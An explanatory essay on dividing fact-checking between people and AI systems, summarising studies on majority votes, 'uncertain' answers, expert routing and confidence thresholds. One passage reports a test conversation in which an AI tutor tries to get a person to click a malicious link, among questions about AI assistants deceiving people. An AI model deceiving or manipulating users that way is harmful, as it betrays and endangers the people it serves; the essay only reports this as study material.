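In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, the average rater was right on 75.1% of sentences. Using the most common answer from the five or six people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, but took five or six times as much work.

A majority vote helps less when everyone finds the claim hard. If three checkers each have a 75% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, the majority is right only 57% of the time, and if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right less often than a single checker. Checkers may also share a mistake, such as a popular false belief, in which case their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain.

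An "uncertain" option could improve a majority vote by keeping guesses out of it. Suppose one checker has a 95% chance of being right and two others have a 55% chance. If all three must vote, the majority is right about 77% of the time, because the two less reliable checkers can outvote the first. If those two answer "uncertain", the first checker's answer decides the result and is right 95% of the time. In Shah and Zhou's study, majority votes had fewer errors when workers could skip questions, although the workers' payment had also changed.

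The editor also needs a rule for ties. Jain and colleagues counted a tie as "Inaccurate", which favours that verdict on the sentences people disagree about most. The editor could record a tie as "uncertain" instead.

### Evidence and experts

Looking for evidence takes time, and the easiest evidence to find may be misleading. Aslett and colleagues found that searching online increased belief in false articles as well as true ones. A checker who can consult the original source is more likely to resolve her doubt.

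In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how 22 people checked statistical claims in an article against the dataset behind it. FYI is a browser extension with an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a data table and a charting tool. Readers can use these in any order and must enter the verdict themselves. Some participants started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some started with the data and then consulted the AI, and others used both side by side. They mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions.

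Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its answers were inconsistent. But the tools share a dataset, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate sources. A chart drawn from that dataset cannot correct its errors or supply relevant figures it lacks. The study describes how people gather evidence, but it does not show whether the tools made their verdicts more accurate, because all participants had the same tools.

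An expert costs more than a second ordinary checker but may be the only person who can answer. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "uncertain" scores 0. An expert who is right on 90% of the doubtful claims earns an average of 0.6 points per claim, so the editor should consult her if her fee per claim is less than the value of 0.6 points. A second checker who is right on 75% of them earns an average of 0, which is no better than leaving the claims undecided.

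Experts who receive only doubtful claims can be misled by how those claims were selected. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, about 65% of statements were true, but only 57% of those the AI was unsure about were. An expert who assumed the 65% rate applied to the doubtful claims would be too inclined to answer "true". Her error rate would also look worse than that of colleagues who had kept the easy claims, even if she was better at the job.

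### Dividing the work between people and an AI

Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. Their fact-checker, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "Accurate", its confidence was 61%.

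The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. The next table shows why this worked. Its first row can be calculated from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

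People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the sentences that were hard for the AI. Having people judge those 280 sentences raised total accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. They divided raters into ten groups, one without assistance and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The final figure in the last row is an estimate from the other two.

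| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but people also accepted many of its errors. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but without evidence also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

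Search results alone made little difference (68.7% accuracy). In another version, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly lower than that of unassisted raters. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version, so many may have ignored it.

Of the nine forms of assistance, only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. With nine comparisons, one significant result could easily arise by chance. When the researchers repeated this form of assistance with more raters per sentence, individual accuracy was 75.1%, and the majority vote was right on 84.5% of sentences. Using these majority votes for the sentences the AI was unsure about raised total accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance.

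Practice may explain much of that last improvement. The raters who saw quotations may have included people from the earlier experiments, but they were compared with unassisted raters from the first experiment. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, almost as many as the earlier group with quotations. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new checkers may therefore be useless or harmful once they have learned the job.

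All forms of assistance also made raters slower. Raters still followed the AI's wrong verdicts when offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right.

### What the raters could not report

Jain and colleagues discouraged raters from skipping sentences or choosing "Can't confidently assess", which is a reasonable way to collect as many verdicts as possible. Even a verdict with a 55% chance of being right adds a little information, if the analyst knows how much weight to give it.

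But the accuracy figures count "Can't confidently assess" ratings as errors. If 5% of the ratings in the first experiment had been of this kind, the average accuracy of 75.1% would mean that raters were right in 79% of their other ratings.

The results also can't show whether people and the AI are unsure of the same sentences. Suppose raters had been able to answer "uncertain" and had done so on 100 of the 280 doubtful sentences, and that the majority would have been right on only 50 of those. The majority would then have been right on about 83% of the other 180, and the researchers could have sent only the 100 to experts. Sorting the sentences this way would not have helped if people's doubts were unrelated to their errors.

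Some of the data needed to answer this question already exists. After each verdict, raters said whether they were "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" or "completely" confident, but the researchers did not use these ratings in their analysis.

### Showing the AI's top two answers

Passing an AI's doubtful items to people worked for Jain and colleagues because people did better on those items than the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, including ones about long stories, graduate-level science, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

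The researchers chose the questions on which the AI was least confident and tested different forms of assistance on 122 of them. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One group of people worked without assistance, and another saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third group saw each question split into smaller parts and answered the parts the AI was unsure of, and the AI then combined the answers.

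| Share of answers that were right | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible in that case, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13.

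Xu and colleagues regard the difference as evidence of over-reliance. People adopted one of the AI's two suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But seeing the suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and Jain and colleagues would call it over-reliance only if it had. "Wrong" here refers to the AI's main answer, so one of the two suggestions could still be right. People who adopted a suggestion when the main answer was wrong gave the right answer 22% of the time.

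Seeing the top two answers did help people catch up with the AI, which was right on 37.7% of the questions by itself. But an editor who paid people to answer with this help would have gained almost nothing over using the AI alone. Leaving the questions undecided would have been better, unless wrong answers did very little harm. Even if a right answer gains 1 point and an error loses only 1, answers that are right 38% of the time lose about 0.23 points each on average.

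Questions that an AI is uncertain about may be even harder for people than for the AI. Without assistance, participants answered 28% of these questions correctly, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters had outperformed the AI on the sentences it was uncertain about. The participants were also not specialists, and fewer than 10% of individual answers were right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Passing such a question from one participant to another would therefore rarely have produced the right answer.

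On a larger set of 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the best method of dividing them between the AI and unassisted people raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so giving people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor way to find them. On the conversations about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

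Splitting questions into parts seems to have helped with some factual questions that required several searches, but it produced only wrong answers on the doubtful questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

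### When should the AI decide alone?

An editor could let an AI decide alone on any claims that it judges better than people do. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to choose those claims. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, which could not search the web. For each statement, participants saw the AI's probability that it was true and entered their own on a slider. Participants could search online, and they earned more for accurate answers.

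The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities, so an editor who always follows the AI can work out how often she will be right. If it gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, she answers "true" and is right 81% of the time. If it gives 24%, she answers "false" and is right 76% of the time. The table compares these rates with the researchers' estimates of how often people were right when they saw the same probabilities.

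| AI's probability that the statement is true | Following the AI | People who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. To maximize correct verdicts, the AI should therefore decide alone when it is confident, and people should judge the rest.

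When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they gave too little weight to the probability it gave. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they already knew or had found out, not to distrust of the AI. When participants said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. An "uncertain" option would probably not catch these errors, because the people who made them reported no doubt. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but the researchers found this did little harm.

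From the first stage, the researchers predicted how accurate several policies would be.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without advice | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide with advice | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% |

In the second stage, they tested the four policies that involve people and a simpler version of the advice with only three levels. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for all five. The last two policies in the table did not differ significantly, so once the AI had decided the easy statements, its advice on the others added almost nothing. This makes sense, because a checker learns little from being told a statement has a 57% chance of being true.

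Advice is much more useful when people must make every decision, which an editor might require for legal or ethical reasons. In that case, advice raised predicted accuracy from 67.3% to 73.5%, and the three-level version reached 73.2%.

These policies are meant to maximize the number of right verdicts, so they never leave a statement undecided. The slider didn't allow people to stay undecided either, since the researchers recorded an answer of exactly 50% as "false". An editor who loses 3 points for an error should leave some statements undecided. When the AI gives a statement a 57% chance of being true, people who see this are right 64% of the time, so their verdicts lose an average of 0.44 points each. She should ask them to answer only when they are at least 75% sure and to mark the rest "uncertain", although their overconfidence would limit how well this worked.

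The case for asking people at all also weakens as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the article, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.
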